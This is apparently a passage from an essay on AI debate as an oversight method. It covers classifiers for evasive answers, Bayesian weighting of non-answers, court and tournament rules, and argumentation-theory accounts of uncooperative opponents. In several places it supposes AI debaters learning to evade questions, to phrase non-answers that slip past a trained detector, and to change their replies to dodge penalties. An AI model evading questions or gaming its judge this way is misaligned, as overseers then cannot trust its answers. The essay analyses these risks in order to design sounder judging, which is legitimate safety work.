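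The competition scored programs with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A label's F1 combines precision (the share of the program's uses of the label that were right) with recall (the share of true cases it found). The best program scored 0.89 on the three classes and 0.68 on the nine labels. The evaluation set had 237 pairs, each labelled by two annotators. The organisers accepted a match with either annotator, so the scores are somewhat generous.

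The winning team and several other leading teams first chose among the nine labels and then converted their choice to one of the three classes. A judge might also do better by identifying the kind of reply a debater gave before deciding whether it was clear.

Ștefan and Nisioi got similar scores with general-purpose language models. On the Romanian interviews, GPT-5.4 scored 0.76 on the three classes and 0.67 on the nine labels, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.75 and 0.68. Newer models may do better, but it is hard to say what a perfect score would mean because annotators disagree.

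### False alarms

An average score does not show the mistakes that matter most in a debate. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that its program mainly confused ambivalent answers with clear ones, as human annotators also did. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes the program that came third. On a development set of 308 pairs, its first stage recognised 78% of ambivalent answers and 84% of clear ones. The second and final stage raised the figure for ambivalent answers to 87% but lowered it to 68% for clear ones.

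That would produce many false accusations in a debate where most answers are clear. If 10 of 100 answers were ambivalent, the program, with the same error rates, would flag about 9 of them and 28 of the 90 clear answers, so about three quarters of its flags would be wrong. The problem is smaller in the American interviews, because 59% of the answers in the training data were ambivalent. The program could still usefully draw the judge's attention to a reply, as long as the judge then compares the reply with the question.

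### How far politicians resemble AI debaters

Politicians and AI debaters both have reasons to avoid damaging answers, and both can learn how. *Answers and Evasions* (Clayman, 2001) describes a media adviser who, during a commercial break, told a politician to "turn" questions about abortion towards what he wanted to discuss. Training could teach an AI debater to do the same, because it reinforces any evasive reply that wins.

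Parliamentary questioning is closer to AI debate than a television interview is, because the questioner is an opponent. Bull and Strawson, in *Can’t answer?*, studied 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions and found that Theresa May replied to 11% of the questions from the opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn. But no judge declared a winner after each session. An AI debater that left as many questions unanswered might lose, so AI debaters could evade at a very different rate.

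Besides an opponent who may know the source, the judge of a written AI debate has the advantage that the transcript leaves out no tone of voice or facial expression. Thomas and colleagues list the lack of these cues as a limitation of their transcripts. Ștefan and Nisioi found that general, partial and deflecting replies in interviews tended to be much longer than direct ones, but length is a less useful clue in AI debate because many protocols limit every speech to the same length.

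A classifier trained on presidents' answers may therefore miss evasion by AI debaters. If developers used it to train debaters, the debaters might also learn to phrase non-answers in ways it doesn't detect. Developers would need to keep collecting labelled examples from their own debates.

### What a non-answer shows about the claim

Even if the judge correctly identifies a non-answer, the claim may still be true. What matters is how much more often debaters fail to answer when their claim is false. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

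odds that the claim is false after a non-answer = odds before × (rate of non-answers when the claim is false / rate when it is true).

Suppose Alice's claim is true in 100 of 200 debates, and she fails to answer in 60% of the debates where it is false and 30% of those where it is true. The judge would see 60 non-answers when her claim is false and 30 when it is true. After a non-answer, the probability that her claim is false is 60/90, or two thirds. If she answers, that probability falls to 40/110, or 36%.

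The conclusion depends on how often honest debaters fail to answer. In this table, the rate for false claims stays at 60% and the odds beforehand are even. All the rates are illustrative.

| Non-answers when the claim is true | Probability that the claim is false after a non-answer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 92% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 45% | 57% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 44% |

If honest debaters fail to answer 60% of the time, a non-answer is no evidence of dishonesty. The rate might be that high when Bob asks which step of an obfuscated argument is wrong, since even an honest debater may be unable to find it. If he asks for a figure from a table that both debaters have read, an honest debater should nearly always answer, so the 5% row is a better guide.

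The judge's conclusion should also depend on the other evidence. If the judge already thinks Alice's claim is 90% likely to be true, a non-answer that doubles the odds against it raises the probability that it is false from 10% to only 18%.

Mistakes in recognising non-answers weaken the inference further. Suppose the judge relies on a program that flags 87% of non-answers and 32% of real answers, roughly as the program that came third did. If non-answers still make up 60% of the replies supporting false claims and 30% of those supporting true ones, the program would flag 65% of the first group and 49% of the second. A flag would then raise the probability that a claim is false from 50% to only 57%.

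Alice's non-answer also leaves her claim without the support Bob asked for. The judge can decline to rely on the claim for that reason alone, without concluding that it is false.

### How courts and debating tournaments treat missing answers

US civil courts have a rule about evasive answers in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must give the other information. Under Rule 37(a)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an evasive or incomplete answer "must be treated as a failure to disclose, answer, or respond." This sounds severe, but the text reproduced by Counsel Stack limits the rule to "purposes of this subdivision (a)", which deals with getting a court to order an answer. The procedure runs as follows:

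1. The side that asked the question tries in good faith to get an answer without involving the court, a requirement in the version of the rule published as OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 37*.
2. If that fails, it can ask the court to order an answer.
3. The court decides whether to give the order. According to a table of remedies from U.S. Courts, the losing side pays the costs of this step unless its position was substantially justified or payment would be unjust.
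4. If a party disobeys the order, the court can impose separate sanctions.

Subdivision (a) therefore gives the questioner a way to get a proper answer, but it does not tell the court to assume that the missing information would have hurt the other side. Another part of the rule allows much harsher sanctions for failing to respond at all. Courts have disagreed about whether an evasive answer is enough to trigger those sanctions, as Michael Berman explains in a commentary on a 2024 case in Maryland.

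Judges in competitive debating can be much harsher on a missing answer. The *General Debate Judge Guide* for student tournaments tells judges to treat an argument as valid if the other team ignored it or answered it poorly, even if they disagree with it. Students do not choose their side, and the guide makes the opposing team responsible for pointing out errors. According to Vancouver Debate's *Concede (or “Concession”)*, judges in the Public Forum format generally accept unanswered arguments, but the team that made them must still explain why they matter. Judges in the World Schools and British Parliamentary formats do not always accept them.

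This convention suits a contest in which judges should set their own opinions aside, but it is a poor guide to the truth. With the rates of 60% and 30%, a non-answer makes a claim 67% likely to be false, yet under the convention the judge would treat the matter as settled. The convention would also reward a debater for making more arguments than the opponent has room to answer.

The convention also applies to arguments, and an unanswered question may contain no argument to accept. If Bob asks how many patients died and Alice ignores him, he has not established any number. To give the judge something to accept, he would have to make a claim of his own, such as "The report contains no separate count of deaths".

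The legal approach fits the inference better, because asking again can make a non-answer more informative. An honest debater who misunderstood the question can answer the second time. Suppose that honest debaters fail to answer twice in a row in 10% of cases, and dishonest ones in 50%. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, two non-answers would make it 83% likely to be false, compared with 67% after one.

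### Why a fixed penalty goes wrong

With a fixed penalty, the judge treats every non-answer as equally strong evidence. Suppose developers tell the judge to halve the odds that a claim is true whenever its defender fails to answer. That is right if defenders of false claims fail to answer twice as often as defenders of true ones, as in the example with rates of 60% and 30%. If both fail to answer equally often, a non-answer isn't evidence either way, but the penalty still lowers the probability of a true claim from 50% to 33%. The penalty is too small for a question that honest debaters nearly always answer.

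With a fixed penalty, a judge can also count the same gap several times. If the report has no separate count of deaths, Alice cannot give the deaths in each group, in each month or among older patients. Bob could ask about all three, and the judge would lower the probability of her claim from 50% to 11%, despite learning almost nothing new from the later questions.

The weight of a non-answer should therefore depend on the question. Developers could estimate it by running debates on questions with known answers and counting non-answers separately for the right and wrong sides and for each kind of question. If they put 50 questions to each side, and one side failed to answer 60% of them and the other 30%, the difference would be about three times its standard error, so they could be fairly confident that it was real. They would need about 440 questions to each side to be as confident of a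 difference between 60% and 50%.

None of the debate experiments described earlier measured these rates, so any penalty chosen now would be a guess. Researchers would also need to measure the rates again after training, because debaters who lose points for non-answers will change how they reply.

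## What does argumentation theory permit when the other side will not cooperate?

A judge can give less weight to a claim when its defender will not answer questions about it, but the opponent still has to decide what to say next. Suppose Bob has asked Alice twice how many patients died in a drug trial, and both times she has replied that he knows nothing about medicine. He could ask again, move on, complain about her conduct or insult her in return. Argumentation theory, the study of how people argue and how they should, offers several accounts of what he may reasonably do, though these were developed with human arguers in mind.

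### Aristotle's bad partner

In *Topics*, Aristotle gives advice on arguments in which a questioner tries to refute a position by getting its defender to grant a series of steps. If the defender refuses steps he ought to grant, the questioner cannot build a correct argument, because the result depends on both of them. Aristotle concludes that the questioner must sometimes attack the defender instead of the position, when the defender is lying in wait for the questioner and has become abusive. He accepts this reluctantly, and writes that once people lose their tempers, their discussion becomes a contest.

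Aristotle calls anyone who hinders the common business of an argument a bad partner, whether a questioner who asks contentious questions or a defender who will not grant the obvious answer. He also judges an argument separately from the person who made it. A questioner may argue as well as the situation allows and still make a poor argument, because the defender gave him nothing better to work with. If Alice will not say which table she relies on, for example, Bob has to attack every table she might mean, and his speech will look scattered through no fault of his own.

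In another passage in *The Complete Aristotle*, he explains how to recognise such a defender. A man shows ill temper if he has no counter-example to a general claim that many instances support, but still refuses to grant it. He looks worse if he cannot even attempt a counter-proof. But offering one does not clear him of ill temper, since people often argue against common opinions.

Aristotle calls argument that aims only at victory "eristic". In a passage quoted in *Dialectic And Eristic* (2014), he compares eristic arguers to contestants who will do anything to win. He did not condemn all opposition, though, and King (2021), in *Adversarial argumentation and common ground in Aristotle's Sophistical Refutations*, uses his account of illegitimate contests to argue that some adversarial argument is legitimate. Krabbe (2009), in *Cooperation and Competition in Argumentative Exchanges*, finds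 both cooperation and competition in Plato's dialogues, and two corresponding trends in argumentation theory ever since.

### The rules of a critical discussion

Pragma-dialectics, a school founded by the Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, has worked out the cooperative side in most detail. Its central idea is the critical discussion, which *Investigations and the Critical Discussion Model* (2006) describes as an ideal model of a discussion in which two parties agree to try to resolve a disagreement by using arguments and following a rational procedure. They resolve it only if the arguments lead one of them to give up a standpoint or a doubt, so a compromise or a coin toss would settle the disagreement but not resolve it.

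The model has four stages:

1. In the confrontation stage, the parties establish what they disagree about.
2. In the opening stage, they agree on who will defend what, and on their shared starting points.
3. In the argumentation stage, one party defends a standpoint and the other criticises it.
4. In the concluding stage, they decide whether the defence succeeded, and one of them withdraws.

The short version has ten rules. Six deal most directly with uncooperative conduct, and the examples below apply them to Alice's claim that the drug lowers mortality.

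| Rule | What it requires | How Alice could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Neither party may stop the other from advancing or questioning a standpoint | She tells Bob that he has no business asking |
| Obligation to defend | A party who advances a standpoint must defend it on request | She refuses to name the result that shows lower mortality |
| Standpoint | Criticism must concern a standpoint that the other party has really put forward | She refutes the claim that the drug is useless, when Bob only doubts its effect on deaths |
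| Relevance | A defence must consist of arguments that bear on the standpoint | She describes how much better the patients felt |
| Starting point | Neither party may treat a disputed point as agreed | She argues from the assumption that the drug works |
| Concluding | After a failed defence, the defender gives up the standpoint | She repeats her claim after Bob has quoted equal numbers of deaths |

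Pragma-dialecticians define a fallacy as any move that breaks one of the rules and so makes it harder to resolve the disagreement on its merits. Threats and personal attacks are both fallacies because they can keep the other party from speaking freely. By this standard, all of Alice's replies in the table are fallacies, and so is refusing to concede after a failed defence.

### What the rules take for granted

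The rules can lead to a resolution only between people who want one and are in a position to reach it. In 1993, van Eemeren, Grootendorst, Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs called these background requirements higher-order conditions and the rules themselves first-order conditions.

Second-order conditions concern the minds of the parties. Each must be willing to listen, accept that the other may be right, and have no stake in who wins. Each must also be able to express an opinion, follow the other's, and drop a view that does not survive criticism. Third-order conditions concern their circumstances. Both must be free to speak, both must have equal time, and neither may have authority over the other. An employee and a manager could both be fair-minded and still fail this last condition if the manager decides whether to renew the employee's contract. *Subjectivity and Governance in Procedural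 Theories of Argument* extends the 1993 account by examining what sort of person and political order these conditions presuppose.

Hardly any real argument meets all the higher-order conditions. In *Argumentation and disagreement*, Castro Amenábar (2022) calls a setting suboptimal if it falls substantially short of one or more of them, and asks how people should argue in such settings. He focuses on persuasion dialogues, in which two parties disagree and each tries mainly to persuade the other. His earlier work on persistent disagreement appears under the name Diego Castro.

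He places settings on a continuum. In a normal setting, the conditions mostly hold and small departures do not matter. In a hopeless one, the parties have no interest in persuading each other, or nothing could make a resolution possible. Suboptimal settings lie between the two, without sharp borders. The definition describes what an observer should look for, but it gives no measure of how large a departure must be to count as substantial.

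### Why neither "anything goes" nor "business as usual" will do

One possible answer is that the rules of critical discussion stop applying when its higher-order conditions are not met. Castro Amenábar calls this the "anything goes" policy. The argument for it is that if these conditions are prerequisites for a critical discussion, two people who do not meet them are not having one, so an observer has no reason to hold them to its rules.

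He gives two objections. First, people can still recognise a fallacy in a bad setting, such as a threat made during a family quarrel. Second, no real discussion meets every condition, so the policy would permit anything in every discussion, which is absurd. The second objection works only against someone who thinks that the slightest shortfall cancels the rules. A more careful defender could say that the rules lapse only after a substantial shortfall, as Castro Amenábar does. The case against the policy therefore rests mainly on the first objection, which is strong enough because even someone arguing with a liar would recognise that some replies are worse than others.

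The opposite answer, "business as usual", is that the rules apply everywhere. Pragma-dialecticians usually take this view. They treat the critical discussion as a standard for judging arguments, even those that don't resemble it. An observer can use it to assess an academic debate or a married couple's argument, and can call a rule violation in either a fallacy.

Castro Amenábar thinks this policy is too strict. Most people would accept an emotional appeal from a mother to her daughter, for example, even though an observer applying the rules might call it irrelevant. He also objects that the policy gives no guidance in difficult cases. Pragma-dialecticians acknowledge that the main problem in some disputes is that the parties don't seriously want to resolve them, but do not explain what either party should do about it.

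A defender of business as usual could reply that assessing a move and advising a speaker are separate tasks, so an observer may be right that Bob's angry answer was a fallacy without having a better one to suggest. But Bob needs advice, and the only advice he can get from the rules is to keep arguing properly with someone who refuses to do the same.

Pragma-dialecticians call a more flexible version of their theory strategic manoeuvring. In this version, arguers try to be reasonable and to win at the same time, and they commit a fallacy only when the wish to win leads them to break a rule. Whether they have broken a rule may depend on the conventions of the occasion, so a lawyer in court and a guest on a talk show need not behave alike. Castro Amenábar replies that the rules are still binding in this version. It also relies on conventions that may be unclear. Criminal trials have settled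 conventions, but a university talk may not, and people who argue in bad settings often disagree about the conventions too.

### The supernorm

His own answer, the "supernormal" policy, divides an argument into preparation and resolution. During preparation, the parties try to repair the setting or make up for its defects. During resolution, they argue about the original question, and the ordinary rules apply in full. The order can vary, and the two may be mixed. The division is mainly a tool for someone analysing the argument.

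The supernorm is the standard for preparation. When people try to persuade each other in a suboptimal setting, an observer should judge each contribution by how much it helps restore a normal setting or, if that is impossible, compensate for what is wrong. A move that would ordinarily be a fallacy may therefore be reasonable, but this does not mean that a fallacy can support a conclusion. If Bob breaks a rule to make Alice answer, he still has to refute her answer by ordinary argument.

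For restoration, Castro Amenábar relies on the philosopher Michael Gilbert, who thinks most theories of argument focus too much on stated claims. He sees each claim as part of a position that also includes the person's beliefs, attitudes, emotions, insights and values. For example, two parents choosing a school for their daughter may keep arguing about teaching standards without progress because one of them was unhappy at a similar school. They would do better to find out why each feels so strongly. Gilbert calls this approach coalescent argumentation because the parties look for ways to join their positions. He recognises four modes of arguing: logical, emotional, physical and intuitive.

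Restoration suits problems people can change during a conversation, such as distrust, lack of time or an unacknowledged bias. Members of an echo chamber, for instance, have learned to distrust outside sources, so an outsider would have to earn their trust before more facts could persuade them.

Other problems remain whatever the parties do. A manager, for example, is still a manager during an argument. In such cases, Castro Amenábar permits compensation, a more assertive response that draws attention to the imbalance. If one side keeps framing the issue to its own advantage, the other may offset this with an equally partial framing. He allows that this may involve a counter-fallacy (a fallacy used against another fallacy) and notes that other theorists would sometimes permit one as a sanction for unfair play.

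The idea of compensation comes from normative pragmatics, an approach developed by Jacobs in particular. In *Argumentation As Normative Pragmatics*, Jacobs (1998) argues that analysts should study the whole message, including how and when someone says something and what they leave out. Analysts should also ask whether the message opens up or closes down a free exchange of information, and whether it encourages people to examine the reasons for each position or discourages them from doing so.

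Jacobs uses this approach to condemn messages that look acceptable on paper, so it is less lenient than people often assume. In a court-ordered mediation session, a mother was about to describe her plan for the custody of two children when the father interrupted. He accused her of cocaine addiction and of an affair with a minor while the children were locked out in the yard, and he said he had a witness. If true, the accusations would be strong reasons against giving her custody, and he could properly have raised them in court. But in mediation the parents have to reach an agreement themselves, and his taunts and the threat of a witness were better suited to shaming her into concessions than to persuading her.

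Jacobs is equally critical of an advertisement from a Long Island dairy. The dairy showed a three-eyed cow in front of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and asked why Pennsylvania milk gave it a bad feeling. In the text below, it complained only that Pennsylvania milk had travelled too far to be fresh. Jacobs considers the tactic fallacious because shoppers may still think of radiation when they choose their milk, even though nobody would take the cow for a serious claim.

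### Three tests on real arguments

To show that the supernorm is useful, Castro Amenábar looks for cases in which the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Is the setting suboptimal?
2. Does one party make a move that a pragma-dialectician could call fallacious or unreasonable?
3. Does the move help to restore a normal setting or, if that is impossible, to compensate for its defects?

His example of restoration is a university talk by Kevin Folta, a biologist who defends genetically modified crops. Some of the audience suspected him of favouring the biotechnology industry. A hostile man interrupted to say that Folta had just told the biggest lie ever. Folta welcomed this as a chance to have a conversation and said he would love to answer the man's question first at the end, although the man had not asked one. Jean Goodwin, who first analysed the exchange, observed that Folta insisted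 on presuming good faith in people who showed none.

Castro Amenábar considers the setting suboptimal because the heckler would not listen or change his mind. He suggests that Folta broke the freedom rule or the relevance rule by avoiding the accusation of lying and replying to a milder version of what the heckler had said. The answer to the third question is yes, because Folta's manner won the trust of some sceptical listeners. But the heckler left before the end, so the audience benefited while Folta's relationship with the heckler did not improve. Under the supernorm, restoration is supposed to help parties who are trying to persuade each other. The case fits only if the audience counts as a party, as Castro Amenábar seems to assume. That may be reasonable for a public talk, where the speaker mainly wants to persuade the listeners.

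He has also applied the test, outside the thesis, to a newspaper advertisement on abortion that Jacobs had analysed. In it, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops asked readers to urge their senators to ban a late-term procedure. The bishops described the procedure in graphic terms, compared it to mass killings in Germany, Cambodia and Rwanda, and expressed disbelief that the country was even debating it. They were responding partly to material from the National Organization for Women, which had defended the procedure in calm medical language as a matter of myths and facts. Jacobs thought this language was biased too, because it framed the whole issue from the woman's side.

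Neither organisation was likely to change its mind, so the setting was suboptimal. The advertisement assumed what it had to prove, presented its own view as beyond discussion and relied heavily on emotion, which would break the starting point, freedom and relevance rules. Castro agrees with Jacobs that the advertisement still compensated for the other side's framing by showing that an apparently neutral account was one-sided. He admits that nobody knows whether it helped resolve the disagreement in the long run, and thinks it could have been reasonable but ineffective.

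The last case is Donald Trump's press conference of 15 August 2017, after white supremacists and counter-protesters clashed violently in Charlottesville. Trump said what he called the "alt-left" had charged with clubs. Reporters then pressed him on whether he was putting the counter-protesters on the same level as neo-Nazis. Jackson, who analysed the exchange, calls such challenges "call-outs" because they target something a speaker seems to believe but has not openly said.

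Castro Amenábar considers the setting less than ideal because Trump seemed unwilling to justify his views or accept that they could be wrong. The reporters may have broken the standpoint rule by attributing to him a position he had not stated, but they compensated for his reluctance by pointing out what he was implying. The transcript partly supports this. Trump went on to say that one group was bad and that the other was also very violent, which is more definite than his earlier remark that it had been a horrible day. He still did not say whether he thought the two groups were equally bad.

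### How much the cases prove

The supernorm matters only when someone has broken an ordinary rule. Otherwise the ordinary rules would permit the same move, as they arguably do in two of these three cases. Folta put off an objection and offered the objector the first turn. Speakers often do this to get through a talk, and anyone can still raise the objection later. The reporters can also be defended, since they may just have been asking Trump what his position was. Castro Amenábar accepts that their words allow this reading, but he thinks two of the challenges look more like assertions.

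The advertisement is the clearest violation, but it also has the least evidence of any benefit. Castro could answer that his third question is whether a move compensates for a defect, and a move can do that without bringing the parties closer to agreement. On this reading, the advertisement passes because it exposed a bias, but almost any one-sided reply to a one-sided message would also pass. If he instead requires evidence of progress towards a reasonable discussion, the advertisement has not yet passed.

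On a third reading, the test is whether the speaker had good reason to expect the move to help. This test allows for honest failures, and a judge could apply it without waiting for the result. Jacobs's question of whether a message opens or closes discussion could help a judge decide if the speaker had such a reason. Here that is doubtful, because an advertisement that objects to the existence of a debate seems more likely to close discussion, even if it also brings in a perspective that the other side left out.

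The supernorm is also supposed to exclude moves that might escalate a disagreement instead of repairing it. Comparing one's opponents to people who tolerated mass murder could escalate one.

### Who decides that the setting is bad?

Someone has to decide that a setting is defective before anyone can restore it or compensate for it. Castro Amenábar leaves this decision to the parties. At least one of them must recognise the problem and judge whether they can repair it, and he acknowledges that that party may be mistaken. He does not say what should happen if the other party disagrees.

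This gives a dishonest party an excuse. Alice could say that Bob is too biased to listen, and that she may therefore attack his character to compensate. Bob could say the same of her. In the abortion case, Castro finds both organisations unwilling to change their minds. If the women's organisation had replied with a graphic advertisement of its own, it could have claimed to be compensating for the bishops' advertisement, and the two sides could have gone on justifying new attacks this way indefinitely.

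Honest mistakes would also cause trouble. Suppose, for illustration, that a cooperative person misjudges a cooperative opponent as obstructive 10% of the time. When two such people argue, there is a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) that at least one will relax the rules without cause. The other may then reasonably conclude that the setting really is bad.

The parties could remedy this by agreeing on the diagnosis, or on rules that suit their situation. Some theorists leave the regulation of an argument to the people having it, and others expect them to design a procedure that meets their needs. Castro Amenábar does not object when the parties can agree, but he points out that in a suboptimal setting they often cannot. The supernorm lets one of them try to steer the discussion back towards normal without the other's consent. Many pragma-dialecticians would not consider agreement sufficient. They ask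 whether a rule helps to resolve disagreements as well as whether the parties accept it, and van Eemeren gives priority to resolving disagreements.

The parties could also argue openly about whether a move was allowed, in what theorists call a metadialogue, or leave the decision to someone else. The supernorm is a standard for assessing conduct that could guide either procedure, but it does not include one.

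### Limits on what it permits

Barbara Warnick, a scholar of rhetoric, complained that Gilbert's theory does not explain how to tell better arguments from worse ones, although courts, legislatures and scientists have to do so. Castro Amenábar admits that the same complaint could apply to his policy, but replies that her examples are normal settings, in which the ordinary rules or some other fixed standard would apply. His reply is hard to reconcile with his own conditions, because the parties to a criminal trial are not indifferent to the outcome and legislators have strong reasons not to admit that they were wrong. Trials still work because they have strict procedures and someone other than the parties decides. This suggests that a fixed procedure can make up for bad attitudes at least as well as a broad norm can.

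He only partly answers whether the policy would allow extreme measures, such as censoring or isolating an opponent. Argument has moral limits as well as its own rules, so hitting someone with a stick would be wrong even if it helped the discussion. The policy is meant to overcome disagreements peacefully and reasonably, which rules out tactics that work against that purpose. He also suggests borrowing a fairness test from Krabbe and Jan Albert van Laar, who call a strategy fair if it is more or less balanced, transparent and tolerant. Lying would fail this test. A graphic advertisement might be transparent, but it would be hard to call balanced or tolerant.

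He adds that the obligation to follow the ordinary rules is stronger the closer the setting is to normal. Two people in a close relationship who are on the verge of a purely hostile quarrel may use more emotional appeals than participants in a political debate, even if one of the politicians can never admit defeat. This principle is a sensible guard against overreaction, but it assumes that a setting's distance from normal indicates how far the rules should be relaxed.

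### Why a worse setting does not always call for looser rules

The "theory of the second best", from economics, gives a reason to doubt that assumption. It holds that if one requirement of an ideal arrangement cannot be met, it may be better to depart from the others as well. Daoust's *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation* applies the theory to a dispute about whether good arguers should behave as opponents, and illustrates it with a planned visit to a grandmother. Ideally, you would phone to say you are coming and then go. If you are not going to go, phoning brings you closer to the ideal but makes things worse, because it raises her hopes.

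This supports Castro Amenábar's case against business as usual. If Alice will not listen, Bob may do harm by behaving exactly as he would in an ideal discussion. But the theory doesn't justify being rougher in general, because the best response to one failure depends on how it interacts with everything else in the discussion.

Daoust illustrates such interactions with three variables, each running from 0 to 1. The ability to give and respond to reasons is r, and interaction and receptiveness to the other party is i. The variable w equals 1 when arguers care only about the truth and falls as they care more about winning. He supposes that the accuracy of their conclusions is

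F = rw + wi + ir,

and that limited time and attention impose the constraint

r + (wi)² + (w² + i²)/4 = 1.

The first two rows below give his results. The other two are further calculations from the same formulas, for arguers who barely listen to each other.

| Situation | r | w | i | Accuracy F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible combination | 0.577 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 1.218 |
| Arguers must not care about winning | 0.522 | 1 | 0.427 | 1.172 |
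| Little listening, same wish to win as in the first row | 0.861 | 0.668 | 0.2 | 0.881 |
| Little listening, no wish to win | 0.700 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.040 |

In Daoust's example, arguers who listen well are most accurate if they also care somewhat about winning, while those who hardly listen do better if they stop caring about it. A worse setting therefore calls for less rivalry, which is closer to Folta's patience than to the bishops' advertisement. But Daoust chose the functions for illustration and has no evidence that they describe real arguments, and different functions could reverse the result. Bob would need to know what happens when people answer an evasive opponent patiently or harshly, and Castro Amenábar has too few cases to show this.

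### When the case is hopeless

The policy does not apply to hopeless settings. Castro Amenábar considers the supernorm useless if one party has stopped trying to persuade the other, or if nothing could bring them back to a reasonable discussion. Its defenders therefore don't have to justify extreme tactics, but an honest arguer is left without its advice where they may need it most. It is also difficult to tell during an argument whether the setting is hopeless. Folta's heckler looked unwilling to listen from his first words, yet Castro Amenábar classed the setting as suboptimal rather than hopeless.

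Late in the *Topics*, Aristotle allows that it is fair, though bad form, to try anything against someone who will try anything to avoid looking beaten. He also advises against arguing with just anybody. Bob could follow that advice in private life, but not in a debate that someone else has set up, where he cannot choose his opponent. An opponent trained only to win may not try to resolve anything.

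## When may a debater challenge the other's conduct, and when is stonewalling legitimate?

An arguer who cannot walk away from an uncooperative opponent can still object to the opponent's conduct. If Alice tells Bob that he knows nothing about medicine, he can say that her remark breaks the rules, and she can reply that it was fair. This exchange is a metadialogue, a dialogue about their dialogue. Krabbe, in *Metadialogues* (2002), calls the original discussion the ground-level dialogue. A metadialogue is supposed to help the ground-level dialogue reach its goal, but either party can also use one to avoid answering a question.

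Krabbe finds an example in Plato's *Euthydemus*. Socrates asks Dionysodorus a question likely to lead to Dionysodorus's refutation, and Dionysodorus tells him to answer first. Socrates asks whether that is fair, then ironically argues that Dionysodorus, being all-wise about words, must know when he has to answer, and agrees to answer first himself. A similar dispute in the *Protagoras* ends better. Protagoras avoids a question by making a speech, and Socrates complains that he cannot follow long answers. After Socrates threatens to leave, the company negotiates a procedure in which the two men will take turns asking questions and the audience will tell Protagoras "not to ruin the conversation" if he strays from the point.

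### How to charge an opponent with a foul

Most criticism does not need a metadialogue. *Profiles of Dialogue, Types of Criticism, and Fallacies*, the abstract of a lecture, distinguishes four types. In the example of the drug trial, Bob might use them as follows:

- Tenability criticism questions a premise: "Did only 30 patients die on the drug?"
- Connection criticism questions the link to the conclusion: "How do fewer hospital admissions show fewer deaths?"
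- Active criticism includes counterarguments: "A larger trial found no difference."
- Fallacy criticism accuses the opponent of a foul: "You insulted me instead of answering."

Krabbe would move only fallacy criticism to the metadialogue. An unclear word or a weak premise is an ordinary fault that the parties can correct as they go, whereas a fallacy, as he uses the term, is a move that should not have occurred at all. He proposes these rules for dealing with one, here with Bob as the accuser:

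1. After Alice makes a move, Bob can challenge its permissibility, which opens a metadialogue.
2. Bob has to prove that the move was not permissible. Alice only has to resist his argument.
3. Alice must accept any agreements they have already made about the rules.
4. If Bob wins, Alice withdraws the move and pays the costs of the metadialogue. She may make a different move, but she may not respond by challenging Bob's previous one.
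5. If Alice wins, her move stands and Bob pays. His next move must be about the original question.
6. Similar rules apply to challenges within the metadialogue.

The fine for losing a challenge is meant to discourage nit-picking. If the fine is one point, Bob loses 0.2 points on average by making a challenge with an 80% chance of success, and 0.9 points by making one with a 10% chance. If holding up the discussion is worth half a point to him, the weak challenge is no longer worth making. But the fine also deters sound objections that are hard to prove. Krabbe does not specify what the fine consists of.

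A charge of fallacy is itself an argument and may be a bad one. *The Ambitious and the Modest Meta-Argumentation Theses* (Aikin and Casey, 2024) gives an example of a good charge. The argument being criticized is that all dogs are mammals and some mammals are pets, so some dogs are pets. People tend to miss that the conclusion does not follow, because all three statements are true. A critic can expose the fault with an argument of the same form that has true premises and a false conclusion: all triangles are polygons, and some polygons are squares, so some triangles are squares. This proves that the argument about dogs is invalid, but its conclusion is still true. Likewise, if Bob proves that Alice defended her claim improperly, he has not shown that the claim is false.

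### Stopping the regress

Krabbe's last rule allows a metadialogue about the metadialogue. For example, Bob charges Alice with a personal attack, Alice says that his charge is an improper attempt to change the subject, and Bob challenges that reply. Krabbe describes something similar at a 2002 meeting of the International Whaling Commission. The delegates should have been discussing whaling but were arguing about whether Iceland could rejoin as a full member. When the chairman refused to hold a vote, they argued about how to conduct that argument, mostly by shouting "yes" and "no".

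Krabbe considers several ways to stop the regress and admits that none of them solves it:

- The rules could forbid challenges above a certain level. He thinks this "may work for machines" but would seem dogmatic to people.
- A system could remove an illegal move as soon as the other party objects, without any debate, as in formal systems by the logician J. D. Mackenzie. This presupposes that everyone can tell which moves are illegal.
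- A separate "control layer" could handle all disputes about procedure. McBurney and Parsons proposed this for dialogues between software agents, but the question of how to control that layer remains.
- The loser of each metadialogue could pay for it. However, a party who is about to lose can open another level first. Krabbe's advice to anyone who meets such an opponent is to abandon the dialogue.

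The fine is an especially weak deterrent when time is short. If Alice keeps opening new levels, she may eventually owe the costs of three metadialogues instead of one, but she pays nothing if time runs out before anyone has won them.

Debaters have less to argue about later if they agree on the rules in advance. Krabbe, in *On How to Get Beyond the Opening Stage*, lists rules of dialogue, roles and logical principles among the things parties should settle before they exchange arguments. Melchior (2024) examines a possible obstacle to such agreement, the claim that people cannot use argument to reach general agreement on which arguments are rational, because they would also need to agree on how to assess that argument. If the claim is right, parties need some shared standards from the start, or someone has to supply them.

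Stevens (2022) points out in *Silence at the meta-level* that people often need metadialogues most when one party has more power than the other. The weaker party may then feel that starting one is too risky, in which case even a good procedure is of little use to them. For example, an employee who wins an argument by pointing out a manager's fallacy could end up worse off than if they had lost.

### Demanding an end to the detour

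If someone keeps opening needless metadialogues, the other party may want to stop them without arguing each one to the end. Innocenti (2020), in *Halting retreats to metadialogues*, studies how people try to do this. Her example is online discussions of violence against women, which people often interrupt by saying that "not all men" behave this way. In 2014 the writer Brenda Wambui published a post demanding that people stop interrupting like this, using a numbered list of reasons, sarcasm, capital letters and swearing.

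Pragma-dialecticians do not permit demands in a critical discussion, but Innocenti argues that a demand can give people a reason to comply. A speaker who makes a demand claims to be right about both the issue and how to discuss it. The speaker risks resentment if others think the demand goes too far, so they can infer that the speaker expects the position to survive scrutiny. They also risk resentment if they keep interrupting. Innocenti therefore sees demands as a practical form of Krabbe's fine, and in later work she extends the argument to people who interrupt discussions of racism with "not all white people".

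The method has limits. Innocenti acknowledges that Wambui's post did not end the interruptions. She adds that a metadialogue sets back even its winner, because it stalls the original discussion.

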